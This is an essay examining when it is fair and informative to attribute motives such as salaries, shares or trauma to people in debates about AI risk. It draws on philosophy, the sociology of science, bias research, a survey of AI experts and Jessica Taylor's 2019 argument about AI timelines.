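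Smyth insists that good evidence is possible. If a judge gives black defendants 50% more jail time than others for the same crimes, and nothing else explains the gap, he thinks the judge almost certainly has unacknowledged racist attitudes. This resembles the evidence against Jim, in that the sentence changes with the defendant's race while the crime stays the same.

Most debunkers lack evidence this good. Smyth discusses the insult "snowflake", aimed at students who angrily demand that a university fire a professor. The insult implies that these students would be angry at almost anything. To show that, a critic would need to know how they have reacted to other things. The critic could instead argue that the professor did nothing wrong, but then the students' psychology is irrelevant.

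"Shill" works in much the same way in arguments about AI. Calling a researcher a shill implies that she would defend her employer whatever the evidence, so the accuser should be able to point to times when she defended it despite evidence against it. If his real complaint is a mistake in her latest paper, he can point that out without calling her a shill.

Smyth is right that critics should ask what an accusation is for, and many who make accusations in public to people who already agree would struggle to answer. But he goes too far when he says that debunking is always an attempt to humiliate. A colleague who says quietly, "I think you're going easy on this result because you're sick of the project," may only want to help. Smyth's claims about society are less secure than his claims about individuals. He cites a study in which Americans became between five and twenty times as willing to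 attribute bad motives to supporters of the other party over about 50 years, and suggests that habitual debunking is a major cause. But people who already hate each other also debunk each other more, so the causation could run the other way.

Ordinary disclosure does not count as debunking under his definition, which requires a hidden cause. A researcher who states in her paper that she owns shares in the company has not hidden them. A reader who mentions the shares is debunking her only if he adds that they are why she reached her conclusion.

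### Readers who cannot answer the argument

Flowerree and Smyth both want critics to engage with the reasons people give. In a March 2026 talk, *In Defense of Psychologizing*, Alex Worsnip replies that psychologizing is not necessarily uncivil or disrespectful. He also argues that it is often "our only practical recourse for critique", because rebutting stated reasons can achieve only a limited amount.

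*Samuel Alito and the Ethics of Suspicion* (2025), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, discusses such a case. Alito, a conservative justice of the US Supreme Court, says he interprets the Constitution by its original meaning and keeps his politics out of it. The essay argues that his readings match his politics too reliably to be a coincidence. It says he has only once been the sole conservative to side with the liberal justices, and that every other conservative justice has joined them more often.

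The essayist is not a constitutional lawyer and does not expect to find the flaws in Alito's reasoning. Quoting a legal scholar who disagrees with Alito would not help, because a layperson would choose the scholar for agreeing with them. If laypeople may not discuss Alito's motives either, they have no way to criticise him.

This is a serious problem for the advice to stick to the arguments. Politicians and voters are in the same position as the essayist when computer scientists disagree about whether a model can deceive its testers. But the example is a weaker objection to Flowerree's rule than it seems, because Flowerree accepts a person's track record as a way to learn his motives. If Alito's record is as one-sided as the essay claims, she might allow the accusation.

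A pattern like this can also have an innocent explanation. Reading an eighteenth-century text by its original meaning might favour conservative results whoever does the reading. The comparison with the other conservative justices is some evidence against this explanation, though they do not all interpret the law in the same way. An innocent explanation is even more plausible in AI safety, because people who think AI is extremely dangerous are more likely to take jobs at safety nonprofits, and people who think companies can manage the risk are more likely to join the companies. Researchers' opinions would then match their employers' interests even if salaries had never changed anyone's mind. Checking whether people's opinions change after they change jobs would be more informative, although some will have moved because their opinions were already changing.

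A layperson may also choose which judge to suspect based on the conclusion he prefers, just as he might choose a legal scholar. The essay concedes that similar points may apply to some of the liberal justices. If they do, suspecting only one side would distort the layperson's conclusion, as it did for the reader who discounted only one of two testers.

*Samuel Alito and the Ethics of Suspicion* also questions how disrespectful psychologizing is, since partisan reasoning is so common and people's motives are so obscure, even to themselves. This has some force against Flowerree, because telling someone that he has an ordinary human failing hardly treats him as less than human. But if motives are so obscure, the critic should be less sure that he has found the right one.

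Shields (2026), who also replies to Flowerree and Smyth, proposes that people should psychologize those in powerful positions by default and be more hesitant about everyone else. A critic could then question the motives of an AI company's chief executive more readily than those of a junior researcher there. In the proposal's favour, a chief executive will still get a hearing after a blogger dismisses his reasons, whereas the junior researcher may not. But high office is not evidence of bad faith, and a critic who dismisses chief executives by default will also dismiss their honest warnings about their own products.

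### What research communities expect of their members

Scientists have an older answer to the problem of mixed motives, which is to check each other's results. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described *disinterestedness* as one of several norms of science. He meant a norm of the institution, and did not assume that individual scientists care only about the truth. They may want fame, money, or to beat a rival. He saw no good evidence that they are unusually honest, and explained the rarity of fraud mainly by the fact that other scientists check their work. An ambitious chemist has a selfish reason to report an experiment accurately if he expects a competitor to repeat it.

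Merton's account of disinterestedness is therefore a favourable analysis of scientists' incentives. On his account, colleagues can ignore a chemist's ambition as long as they can repeat his experiment. Merton contrasted scientists, who mostly answer to other scientists, with doctors and lawyers, whose clients cannot judge their work. He added that scientists have more opportunity to exploit their authority when they address the public directly. An AI company that announces the result of a private safety test is addressing people who cannot check it, so Merton's reason for ignoring motives does not apply. He was probably too optimistic even about science among colleagues, since they cannot check unpublished results.

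Much of the argument about AI safety takes place online, where people often guess at each other's motives. Some members of the LessWrong community have written rules for this. In "Basics of Rationalist Discourse" (2023), Duncan Sabien tells readers to hold themselves to the absolute highest standard when they directly model or assess other people's internal states, values and thought processes. He also wants them to distinguish their inferences from their observations, and to behave as if their opponents are also trying to reach the truth.

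In "Elements of Rationalist Discourse", published the same year, Rob Bensinger asks people to present their beliefs and impressions as their own and to flag inferences as inferences. Under the heading of goodwill, he asks them to reward good reasoning more than most people naturally do, and to lean towards rewards over punishments unless someone has set aside a space for rougher discussion.

Neither writer bans claims about motives, but a critic who followed their advice would make a claim the researcher can answer. Instead of "she says the model is safe because of her shares", he might write that she has praised three small tests whose results favoured her company and rejected two similar ones whose results went against it, that he suspects her shares have something to do with it, and that he has not checked whether the rejected tests had other faults.

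Zack Davis objected to calling lists of discussion norms like these "rationalist". He wanted the norms to be derived from the laws of good reasoning, much as an engineer can use the laws of physics to explain why one motor design is better than another. His main target was Bensinger's goodwill rule. He asked why people who prefer punishments to rewards should be any more likely to get the wrong answer.

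Davis accepted that there might be a practical case for leaning towards kindness. A worker who arrives ten minutes late gets into trouble with the boss, while one who arrives ten minutes early just reads a magazine, so it makes sense to set off early. Similarly, a comment that is too harsh may start a long quarrel, while one that is too gentle is only a little less clear. He wanted the list to say this explicitly. Bensinger agreed that goodwill looked a bit odd on the list, and said he thought it mattered but was not sure why. Another participant suggested that it matters because people who don't expect goodwill hear disagreement as hostility and start using arguments as weapons, which makes them reason badly.

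Davis's challenge is a good test of the rule about other people's minds. Part of the rule follows from ordinary reasoning about evidence. Observers see what a researcher does, and several different motives could explain it, so anyone who is confident of one motive is usually overconfident. But that applies equally to friendly guesses, such as that she cares only about the truth. To justify a higher standard for hostile guesses, one has to add, as Flowerree and Smyth do, that a false accusation does more harm than a false compliment.

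### Does early trauma explain alarm about AI?

In one online discussion, a writer asked readers to suppose that many very smart people carry trauma from before they could speak. The writer suggested that when such a person is alarmed about AI, a frightened inner child may be using the subject to get attention, and may be choosing words for their effect rather than their truth.

A reader replied that trauma was an implausible explanation. A wide range of accomplished researchers had laid out arguments, collected data and concluded that AI poses a serious risk to human existence. For trauma to explain this, most of them would need to have suffered childhood trauma that distorts their judgement of AI but not of other questions, where we can already see whether they succeed. The reader thought that people already talked too much about psychology and should return to theory and experiments.

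The writer replied that this slightly misread the suggestion, which was that bad psychological influences are present and that strong ones make it harder to tell what is real. The writer put the chance that AI risk is entirely a psychological projection close to zero. They left the possibility open because they had seen other very basic beliefs turn out to be projections, not because they had found refutations of the arguments for the risk.

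Under Flowerree's rule, nobody in this exchange was in a position to know that alarmed researchers were in bad faith. The writer did say "suppose", and Flowerree allows people to try out a psychological explanation without endorsing it. But she notes that a question can work as an accusation. If Brad asks Sarah whether she is just hormonal, Sarah has to show that she isn't. A researcher who hears that her alarm may come from trauma in infancy is worse off than Sarah, because she would not expect to remember the trauma and so cannot deny it convincingly.

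Under Sabien's standard, the writer would have to say what evidence could count against the idea. One could compare rates of early trauma among researchers who are alarmed about AI and similar researchers who are not, or check whether the alarmed researchers also overestimate other dangers. The writer offered neither test in the exchange. Without one, a critic could also use trauma to explain why other researchers are calm, since a painful infancy might just as easily lead someone to ignore danger.

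The reply also has a weakness, because people who are reliable when they quickly find out they are wrong can be unreliable when they don't, as with most forecasts about future AI systems. Fears that experience would correct in other fields could persist in these forecasts. The reply makes it unlikely that trauma explains why the field exists, but fear may still raise some researchers' risk estimates.

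Researchers can question their own reasons without wronging anyone, and Smyth explicitly exempts people who examine their own psychological histories. Another participant in the discussion suggested remedies that do not require a diagnosis, such as more empirical research and a social life outside the field.

### Claims that name nobody

The suggestion about trauma named no individual, but it cast doubt on the reasons of everyone alarmed about AI. So a writer can psychologize people without naming them.

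Flowerree's rule applies to the judgement that a person's stated reasons are not her real ones, which a good deal of incentive analysis never makes. In her example, someone tells Mary, a philosopher, that she rejects a well-known distinction in her subject only because she went to Harvard. Mary can reply that Harvard introduced her to the arguments, and that the arguments are her reasons. Similarly, a grant may lead a researcher to spend three years studying deception in AI models, and what she finds may convince her that the problem is urgent. An analyst who traces her interest to the grant explains how she came across the evidence without denying that the evidence is what convinces her.

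The rule does apply if a critic says that people at AI companies play down the risks because they own shares, and then uses this to dismiss one employee's argument. Flowerree considers a similar move about race. Even if most members of a dominant group deceive themselves about their racial attitudes, you cannot tell whether the friend at lunch is one of them or is simply badly informed. Flowerree calls it bad reasoning to go from "many members of this group" to "this member".

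Facts about a group change the odds for its members. If 70% of shareholders judge their company too favourably, and you know nothing else about a particular shareholder, you should think it 70% likely that she does. But 70% is well short of knowledge, and the other 30% could fairly complain if you assumed they did the same. You can avoid this by asking all of them for the same evidence, as an auditor checks every department's accounts without first deciding who is stealing.

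The size of the group also matters. A claim about the motives of a company's safety team doesn't name anyone, but if the team has four members, everyone who knows them will know who is meant.

Smyth exempts impersonal debunking from his criticism because it does not attribute bad motives to particular people. The economist Robin Hanson, who co-wrote a book about hidden motives in everyday life, objected to this exemption in *The Debunking of Debunking*. He argued that a general claim humiliates a large group at once, so Smyth's reasons apply equally to it. Hanson is right about a claim such as "AI safety researchers are in it for the status", which lowers a particular group in other people's eyes. Smyth himself complains about people who attribute bad motives to their political opponents as a group. Hanson's objection is less convincing for claims about everybody, like those in his book,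 because nobody loses standing relative to anyone else if all people have hidden motives.

The argument over Davis's objection included a good example of incentive analysis that accuses no one in particular. One participant pointed out that where polite people control the votes and the moderation, blunt people have an incentive to exaggerate how much work politeness takes. Another agreed, but said that this only makes their complaints weaker evidence, and that politeness might really take a lot of work. Then someone who likes to be blunt said that following the rules took so much effort that he posted far less than he otherwise would, but that he still wanted the forum to keep them. His complaint is better evidence than most that politeness takes work, because an incentive to get rid of the rules cannot easily explain it.

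## Does talk of motives draw attention away from technical evidence?

A claim about motives can be perfectly fair and still do harm if it stops people from looking at the evidence. Scott Alexander objected along these lines in 2019, when a blogger blamed short AI timelines (forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon) on incentives. The objection combines four premises:

1. People judge other people's motives badly.
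2. Charges about motives persuade readers more than they should.
3. Every side can make such charges, so they do not help to settle who is right.
4. Arguing about motives uses up attention that the evidence needs.

Someone who accepts all four claims will probably conclude that people who want to know how dangerous AI is should avoid discussing motives. But one can accept only some of the claims. Researchers also know much more about how people judge motives than about how discussing motives affects people's attention.

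### Guessing what drives other people

When the test-preparation company Kaplan surveyed 486 aspiring lawyers, 64% said they had chosen law because it appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12% thought this of their peers, and 62% thought their peers had chosen it for the money. *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) gives this survey as an example of what the psychologist Chip Heath calls the *extrinsic incentives bias*. People tend to think that others care more than they themselves do about outside rewards such as pay and job security, and less about learning something or doing worthwhile work.

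To test such guesses, Heath gave 74 MBA students a list of eight motives for working. Four were outside rewards (pay, benefits, job security and praise from a manager) and four were inner ones, such as learning new things. The students ranked the motives for themselves, then guessed the average rankings of their classmates and of managers and customer service staff at Citibank. Heath had real rankings from all these groups and promised $10 to anyone whose guesses were accurate enough.

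22% of the students put an outside reward first for themselves, but 85% expected the customer service staff to do so. They thought the staff would care most about pay, which the staff ranked seventh out of eight. Their guesses were worse than random, with an average correlation of −0.30 between the guessed order and the real one. About half of the students expected to win the $10, and 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone else had the same motives as themselves, 62% would have won.

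The students guessed more accurately about their classmates, and showed no clear bias about them in this experiment. But Heath found the bias in guesses about classmates in two later experiments, with 47 and 94 MBA students, even after he allowed for people's wish to think their own motives nobler. In one experiment, the bias was larger when students disliked the classmate's line of work. Those who disliked accounting were especially sure that accountants cared about things like money and job security. An AI researcher who finds a rival's topic tedious could easily make the same mistake about why anyone would work on it.

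Heath found the bias even among 54 Citibank employees who saw each other every day. Customer service staff thought that even a friend on their own team cared more about outside rewards than they themselves did. But when managers judged a worker they had picked out as especially keen to learn and to help customers, they gave that worker much the same motives as themselves.

Heath mostly measured accuracy against people's own accounts of their motives, and some people may play down their interest in money because it sounds bad. He admits that his studies do not prove which side is wrong, but points out that his students only had to predict what people would say, so they could have allowed for any boasting. A bigger difficulty for disputes about AI is that he asked why people work, not why they believe things. Someone can take a job for the pay and still have excellent reasons for her opinions.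 A critic who attributes her opinions to her salary has to guess how much she cares about money, which people tend to overestimate, and then guess that it changed her mind.

People are poor judges of their own biases too. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross report three surveys in which people considered themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, the other students in their seminar, or their fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read how a bias could have affected their ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate. In a final study, people thought a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result was biased, but not their own, which was just as self-serving. Other researchers have often found this *bias blind spot*, even in children, according to *Hypothesized drivers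 of the bias blind spot* (2022).

Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons for the blind spot besides people's wish to think well of themselves. People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, but bias often works unconsciously. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. Researchers who find it obvious that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, will be tempted to ask what is wrong with colleagues who disagree.

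These results support only part of the premise that people judge motives badly. If people notice others' biases but miss their own, an accuser may be right about the person he accuses and wrong mainly in thinking that his own side is unbiased. The blind spot also makes a sincere denial weak evidence. Maya, the invented researcher who gets a bonus for her work on rude chatbots, might sincerely believe that the bonus hadn't affected her, whether or not it had. This is a reason to let other people bring up her incentives, provided they are as willing to discuss their own.

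### Sixty-five explanations of scientific error

Heath and Pronin mostly studied students and other non-scientists. The sociologists G. Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay studied how scientists explain each other's mistakes. *Accounting for error* draws on interviews with 34 biochemists who disagreed about how cells make ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy. Some accepted the chemiosmotic theory, in which a cell moves hydrogen ions across a membrane and uses their return flow to make ATP. Others favoured an older theory that involved a chemical intermediate. Gilbert and Mulkay used pseudonyms for everyone and called the chemiosmotic theory's main advocate Spencer.

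The interviews contained 65 passages in which a biochemist said who was right, who was wrong, and why the others had gone wrong. In 60 of these, the speaker attributed his own view to the experiments and his opponents' views to personal or social causes. In at most five, the speaker explained both sides' views in the same way. Across the interviews, the personal and social causes included prejudice, stupidity, strong personalities, fear of losing grants and threats to status.

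One of Spencer's supporters said that Gowan, an eminent opponent of Spencer's chemiosmotic theory, had been defensive about his own models and too prejudiced to try to understand the new theory, though he also called him brilliant. Gowan, in turn, thought that Spencer's privately circulated grey books, which no referee had reviewed, had won over many students and created "an aura of fact, when there might not have been fact". Textbooks now teach Spencer's theory, but nobody could have predicted that from the way the two sides talked about each other.

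A chemist whom Gilbert and Mulkay call Wisbech changed his account within one interview. He had proposed a theory that partly resembled Spencer's. He described Spencer as naive and ignorant of the relevant chemistry when discussing how their theories differed. But he said that experiments had shown the idea they shared to be basically correct, and that opponents had resisted it because it affected their status.

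Another biochemist, Roberts, was unsure whether Spencer was right about the number of hydrogen ions involved, so he had an explanation ready for either outcome. If Spencer was right, his opponents had rushed their experiments, and if he was wrong, his intuition had misled him. Roberts was more open-minded than most of his colleagues, but his answer shows why such explanations are poor evidence. He had to know who was right before he could choose an explanation, so the explanation could not help him find out who was right. Lewis's Bulver makes the same mistake, except that he never checks whether the claim about the triangle is true.

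Gilbert and Mulkay point out that the biochemists' accounts of each other's motives conflict, and that anyone who believed all of them would have to conclude that every major scientist in the field was incompetent and swayed by something other than evidence. They do not claim that the biochemists were wrong about each other. Some of the accounts may be true, but Gilbert and Mulkay saw no way to tell which. They warn that they studied only one field, mostly through interviews about the past, though they found the same pattern in a letter and in a historical article by a leading biochemist.

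The study is therefore a good reason to distrust what scientists say about their opponents' motives in the middle of a dispute. It applies much less to incentive analysis that does not rely on what opponents say about each other, such as a count of which trials a drug company published.

### Should true and false beliefs have the same kind of explanation?

The biochemists broke David Bloor's rule, set out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Under this rule, a sociologist who attributes Gowan's doubts to his training, career and friends must also ask how these things affected Spencer's supporters. Bloor objected to treating a true belief as if it needed no explanation, but he did not deny that experiments influence what scientists believe.

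The philosopher Larry Laudan defended nearly the opposite rule in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He thought people should look for the social causes of a belief only when they cannot explain it by the reasons for holding it. Laudan was concerned with whether a belief was reasonable, and a reasonable belief can be false. If the experiments of the time favoured a mistaken theory, that evidence is enough to explain why a scientist accepted it, without reference to his career.

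Suppose two researchers read the same test of whether an AI model deceives people, and only one concludes that the model does. Laudan would have us first check whether the results leave room for both conclusions. If they do, we don't need to ask who owns shares. Bloor would have a sociologist ask about both researchers' backgrounds, including that of the researcher the sociologist agrees with.

Laudan's rule suits a historian better than someone taking part in the dispute. Each side thinks the other's reasons are bad, so each will feel entitled to look for social causes behind its opponents' views but not its own. The biochemists could have claimed to be following the rule in all 60 of their one-sided explanations. The rule also treats reasons and social causes as alternatives, but a grant may have led a researcher to read the evidence that convinced her.

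Bloor's rule has the different drawback of giving little help in deciding whom to believe, because a critic who has described the incentives on both sides may still not know who is right. But he might learn that both sides have a reason to exaggerate, as they would if companies and charities both rewarded dramatic results, and he would be less likely to mistake an account of his opponents' incentives for a refutation. A critic can use both rules by checking the reasons first and then, if he goes on to incentives, examining everyone's.

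### How much does a conflict of interest persuade?

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared criticisms of a scientist's data with criticisms of the scientist. The first experiment used 439 American college students, and the second used 199 adults from 39 US states. Everyone read 24 short scientific claims, half of them included only to disguise the study's purpose. The other 12 were about invented or unfamiliar subjects, so that few people would already have an opinion.

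Each participant read six claims alone and six with an added sentence, which made a different kind of criticism each time. In one claim, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The added sentence could be any of six criticisms: that his study had no control group, that he had fabricated some of its data, that he had fabricated data in an earlier paper, that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years, that his degree came from a university with very low standards, or that many of his peers thought him sloppy.

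Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge whether it was true, not whether they liked the researcher. Barnes and colleagues then compared each rating with the average rating for the same claim presented on its own.

| What the added sentence said | Loss of support among students | Loss of support among US adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
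| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher has a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree is from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Peers consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Barnes and colleagues expected the flaw to do more damage than a conflict of interest, but found no significant difference between the two in either experiment. Both kinds of misconduct had similar effects. The sentences about the researcher's degree and sloppiness had no clear effect.

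So a conflict of interest can reduce ordinary readers' support for a claim about as much as a serious flaw in the study. Martinez's readers had only his word to go on, so they may have been right to lower their estimates a lot, like the reader who found out about the charity director's donations. To show that readers overreact to a charge like this, an experimenter would have to show that they end up more sceptical than if they had never heard the claim, or at least more sceptical than the conflict justifies. Barnes and colleagues did not make this comparison, and say they did not address what ought to influence people.

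Students rated one of the claims 3.03 on average when they saw it alone. Adding 0.59, the average effect of a conflict of interest, brings the rating to 3.62, just past the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The comparison is rough, but a reader who had simply stopped trusting the researcher might well choose a number close to the middle.

The small effect of sloppiness is better evidence that people misjudge how much such information matters. A careless researcher's results are unreliable even if she has no stake in them, yet readers barely reacted to a reputation for sloppiness and reacted strongly to a consultant's fee. Perhaps they dismissed the peers' opinion as gossip. But if they care this much more about motives than about competence, someone who wants to discredit a sound experiment would do better to mention its funding than to call the researcher careless.

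The experiments tested the effect of learning about a conflict of interest, much like later experiments on funding disclosure. They don't show that attributing a motive to someone persuades people, because the sentence about Martinez said only that he had been a consultant, not that he made the claim because of the money. An outright accusation might persuade more people, or it might make the accuser look spiteful.

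The participants were also not experts. AI safety researchers can read a paper's methods, often know its authors, and already have opinions. In a survey mentioned by Barnes and colleagues, marine scientists, managers and interest groups said that a researcher's methods mattered much more to his credibility than his source of funding, but given the bias blind spot, they may not know what sways them. The foot powder results are a poor basis for predicting how one interpretability researcher will react to another's shares. They are more relevant to voters and politicians, who often hear about AI experiments in a sentence or two.

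### An accusation for every opponent

Both camps of biochemists had accusations ready, and one of their critics, Pugh, had one that almost no outcome could refute. He rejected Spencer's theory, and nobody was taking up his own. He blamed the scientists who controlled reviewing and meetings, and said they had an absolute technique for keeping an error alive indefinitely. The interviewer asked how Spencer had overcome the same obstacle when his theory was new. Pugh replied that it had taken a long time and violent battles. He added that Spencer's theory could explain things nobody had explained before, though elsewhere in the interview he had called it non-explanatory.

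Pugh could explain Spencer's success by saying that a good theory wins in the end, and his own failure by saying that reviewers can suppress any new theory, without considering that his theory might be mistaken. But if reviewers can suppress any new theory, Spencer should have failed, and if a good theory wins in the end, Pugh has to say what is wrong with his own. Explanations that appeal to money are just as flexible when they fit any opinion an AI safety researcher might hold.

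Even when each side can accuse the other of bias, the evidence may support only one of the charges. The biochemist Sephton complained that referees who supported Spencer had rejected his manuscript, and that scientists who commit themselves to a theory in print become biased against other theories. A colleague who knew Sephton's work said that he was not a victim of such referees. An editor with access to the journal's files could have compared how referees from each camp treated papers from both camps. If Spencer's supporters rejected his opponents' papers far more often than neutral referees did, that would have been some evidence for Sephton's charge, though the editor would still have had to check whether those papers were worse.

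Every side can make charges about motives, but this is only a reason to ignore charges the other side could make just as plausibly. A critic who wants readers to take a charge seriously has to offer evidence that could have turned out differently, such as the referees' records.

### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Disagreement may also have more ordinary explanations than money and status, such as what people have read. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. *P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Prominent researchers' estimates range from about zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

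Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About a tenth replied. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. He also asked whether they agreed with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

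Many experts did not know the AI safety ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. People who knew the ideas better tended to be more worried. Of those who knew *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

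Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, critics who attribute the scepticism to shares or salaries have overlooked a simpler explanation. But the link is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared). Field nevertheless describes the correlation between unfamiliarity and lower concern as strong in the paper's conclusion.

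It is also unclear whether reading about AI's risks makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as showing that disagreement follows partly from differences in exposure to safety ideas, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish that cause. Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked for their opinions again. Concern rose slightly, but too little for him to be confident that the texts had any effect. The experiment is also a weak test of how years in a field might change someone's opinions, because respondents read for only a few minutes.

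The survey cannot rule out incentives either, because Field reports no measure of pay, shares or funding. The people who know safety ideas best often work in AI safety, so familiarity and career are correlated. Asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Salaries might explain the gap, but so might people choosing jobs that suit their opinions.

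Answers to another question fit the salary explanation less well. People in industry (average 1.86) disagreed more than academics (2.29), and slightly more than safety researchers (2.14), with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. All these comparisons are weak evidence, because only about 9% of the sample, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and many of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

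Ignorance can also be a convenient charge. Spencer's supporters said that Gowan had never understood their theory, but he understood it well enough to produce observations that both camps had to work hard to resolve. In Field's survey, the most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of not knowing the relevant subject. But an accuser can test this charge, unlike one about motives, by asking a sceptic to explain instrumental convergence or a worried researcher to explain how engineers train a model. Both can answer without having to prove anything about their motives.

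### Where the attention goes

None of these studies measured whether arguments about motives reduce people's attention to evidence. Barnes and colleagues never paired a conflict of interest with a flaw in the data, so they could not tell whether readers who notice the conflict are more likely to miss the flaw. The claim that talk of motives distracts from evidence also differs from the complaint that talk of human extinction distracts from AI's present harms, which is about two subjects competing for attention.

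Beamish, one of the biochemists Gilbert and Mulkay studied, described something close to this problem. He disagreed with Spencer about some experiments, and thought that each camp believed the other was emotionally involved in the answer. He therefore saw little point in rational argument, and said that his group had not put specific criticisms of the experiments to Spencer. Beamish was unusually fair in recognising that Spencer probably saw him as emotionally involved too, but this did not help, because two scientists who each think the other is beyond persuasion have no reason to exchange criticisms.

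In the same field, however, scientists ran many experiments even as some questioned others' motives. One of Spencer's supporters said that Gowan had measured how fast mitochondria eject hydrogen ions just to suppress the theory. Whatever Gowan's reasons, other scientists could examine his measurements, and both camps did more work on them. Barton, another biochemist, thought that if enough people repeated and extended the experiments, they would eventually settle such disputes.

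A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could give AI researchers a paper with a planted mistake, tell half of them that its author owns shares in the company whose model she praises, and count how many in each group find the mistake. If fewer of the researchers who know about the shares find it, perhaps because they dismiss the paper without reading it closely, the premise is right about them. But more of them might find it, because suspicion makes them read more carefully.

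### What it costs to ignore incentives

Even if all four premises were true, they would not show that people should stop discussing incentives. Readers who ignore incentives would also have to end up with more accurate beliefs than readers who think about them, perhaps clumsily. Barnes and colleagues note that some philosophers argue that attacks on a scientist's motives are not always fallacies, because a conflict of interest can be relevant to the scientist's claims. For example, a reader who refused on principle to ask who paid for drug trials would have had no reason to wonder how many trials the companies had left unpublished.

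Ignoring a speaker's incentives and dismissing the speaker because of them are both mistakes, and the invented testers from earlier show that either can be the worse one. A reader starts out 20% confident that a model is dangerous. If the charity director says it is, she should become 28% confident after allowing correctly for his stake. Ignoring his stake would take her to 69%, while dismissing him would leave her at 20%, which is unfair to him but much closer to the right answer. If the company employee says the model is dangerous, the right answer is 86%. Ignoring the employee's stake again gives 69% and dismissing the employee again gives 20%, so in this case it is far better to ignore incentives than to use them as an excuse not to listen.

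The premise about judging motives holds up best, mainly as a reason not to tell a particular researcher that money explains her opinion. People who say this are likely to overestimate money's influence, overlook their own side's biases and assume from the start that she is wrong. Every side can make such accusations, but that only counts against accusations without specific support. The premises about persuasion and attention may also be right, but nobody has yet shown that lay readers are more suspicious than they should be, or that suspicion keeps experts from reading the evidence.

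Sometimes a question about incentives leads people to check the evidence. Field writes in the abstract of his survey that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the results section, 21% knew it fairly well or better, and the figures there imply that at least 37% knew a little about it. A reader who noticed that the survey was funded by a fellowship whose members include AI safety researchers might check its summary against its tables and find the error. She would not need to know why Field made it, and it could easily be a slip.

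## What happened when short AI timelines were blamed on incentives?

In 2019, Alexander was answering the blogger Jessica Taylor, who had earlier worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" argued that money and social pressure had made forecasts of human-level AI within 20 years more common than the evidence justified. Seven years later, readers can compare her argument with what AI systems have done since.

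### Taylor's argument

Taylor began with an unnamed AI organisation that expected human-level AI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would help others build such AI sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought he had immediately identified the most likely explanation.

Taylor argued that predicting human-level AI soon helps raise money. Someone who wants a large grant has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if human-level AI is close. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won European Union funding, which Taylor put at €1.3 billion, and she said it was widely considered a failure by 2013.

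Fear of a rival can have the same effect. Taylor recalled the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the US Air Force justified its call for more missiles by wrongly claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead. She also saw a precedent in AI in Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government attempt to build intelligent computers that began in 1982. Alarmed Americans responded with a research consortium and a large military programme. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and when it ended, the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to get more government money. Taylor had heard similar reasoning in conversations about AI risk: DeepMind or China would soon build human-level AI, so a more careful group had to build it first and plan in private.

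Taylor also thought the field punished its critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the day could not produce general intelligence. He recalled that AI researchers at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI researcher who disagreed with Dreyfus, deliberately ate with him to show that this was no way to treat a person.

Taylor's recent example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued since 2012 that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was only part of what an intelligent machine would need. In 2018 he tweeted an article in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to agree. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, replied that he and others had long been saying this and were trying to do something about it. A DeepMind researcher told Marcus to submit conference papers instead of writing for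 the New Yorker. Taylor pointed out that Marcus could be right without having a solution of his own. If critics must offer a better way to build human-level AI before objecting to the current one, each criticism comes with a new story about how such AI might arrive soon.

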